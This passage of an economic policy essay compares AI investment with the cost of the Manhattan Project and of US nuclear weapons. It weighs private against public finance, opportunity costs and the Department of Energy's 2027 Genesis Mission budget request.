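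The claim that the economy would collapse without AI investment is probably too strong. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres and hardware was 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, and some of that money went on imported chips. Losing all of it would hurt badly, but the direct effect alone would not bring down the economy. The greater danger is that falling share prices and bad loans would spread the damage. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a news report that says the country has never depended so much on a single industry's construction boom.

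Tooze is right that private finance is the most important difference for anyone using the comparison to ask for money. It removes the main reason the government had to pay for the bomb. It also means taxpayers might end up paying for AI to rescue investors, a risk the Manhattan Project never posed. The Commission's plan would give public money to some of the companies whose conflicts of interest worry Tooze.

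But publicly funded programmes can also be hard to stop. Tooze acknowledges that much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on its arsenal went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. The plants built for the war against Germany and Japan kept running for decades after both countries surrendered. A national AI project would acquire its own contractors, laboratories and members of Congress with jobs to protect.

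### What else the money could buy

Opponents of nuclear weapons have long argued from opportunity cost, or what the same money could have bought instead. Writing for ICAN in *Nuclear Weapons Spending and its Staggering Opportunity Costs*, Sanders-Zakre calculates that US nuclear spending in 2025 could have paid for that year's entire United Nations budget 18 times over, and that Britain's could have given nearly £30 a week to each of the 6.3 million people there who do not have enough to eat.

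One of her comparisons contains an error that weakens her own case. She says the American contribution to the United Nations, $827 million, was 7% of what the country spent on nuclear weapons. It was about 1.2%. The contribution was 7% of that year's $12.4 billion *increase* in nuclear spending.

The same kind of comparison can be used to criticise AI spending. The $46 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI infrastructure would cover the American contribution to the United Nations for more than fifty years. Such comparisons can show what a government values, but cancelling a data centre or a missile would not send the money to hungry families. Congress would have to vote for that separately, and it might cut taxes instead.

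The argument is much stronger when two programmes compete for the same budget. In its 2027 request, the Department of Energy asked for $1.2 billion for its AI office and proposed cutting its Office of Science by $1.1 billion. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. He may be right about the money already awarded, but the department's own figures show the trade-off in the 2027 request. The Manhattan Project's higher cost would be little comfort to researchers who lost grants as a result.

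Private spending also has an opportunity cost, but of a different kind. If Meta built fewer data centres, its shareholders would not give the savings to public causes, but the rest of the economy would have more electricity, construction workers and engineers available. Critics of the AI boom therefore have a stronger case when they focus on these resources than when they cite the total amount spent.

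Campaigners for AI safety readily use the nuclear comparison to describe the danger of AI. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention public funding, an amount, or who should pay.

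In 2025 about a fifth of the planned American nuclear budget, $14.1 billion, was for command, communications and early warning, which includes the systems that help officers rule out false alarms. Campaigners could cite this as a precedent for spending a fifth of any public AI programme on keeping the technology under control, which for the Genesis office would have been about $250 million a year. The proportion has no deeper justification, because most of the nuclear money is meant to ensure that the weapons work when a president orders their use, and no one knows whether the research needed to make AI safe would cost less than $250 million a year or a hundred times more.

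### Which arguments need the cost comparison

If the Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion in the dollars of the time, ten times the accepted figure, its peak share of GDP would have been about 4% instead of 0.4%, and the four technology companies would not be outspending it on that measure. Supporters of a national AI project could then say that the country once afforded a share of GDP equal to over a trillion dollars a year today. Opponents could no longer reply that private firms already spend on that scale, but they could still ask what public money would add.

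Very little else would change. Cancelling a physics grant would be just as much of a loss. Pimpale's argument depends on how the price of an interceptor compares with the price of a missile. The case for public control depends on whether officials would make better decisions than executives, and Tooze's objection depends on who finances AI and what happens if they stop.

The comparison mainly helps show that the country can afford a large sum, but affordability has not been the obstacle so far. Congress turned down $1.2 billion for the Genesis office, which was about 1% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of GDP.
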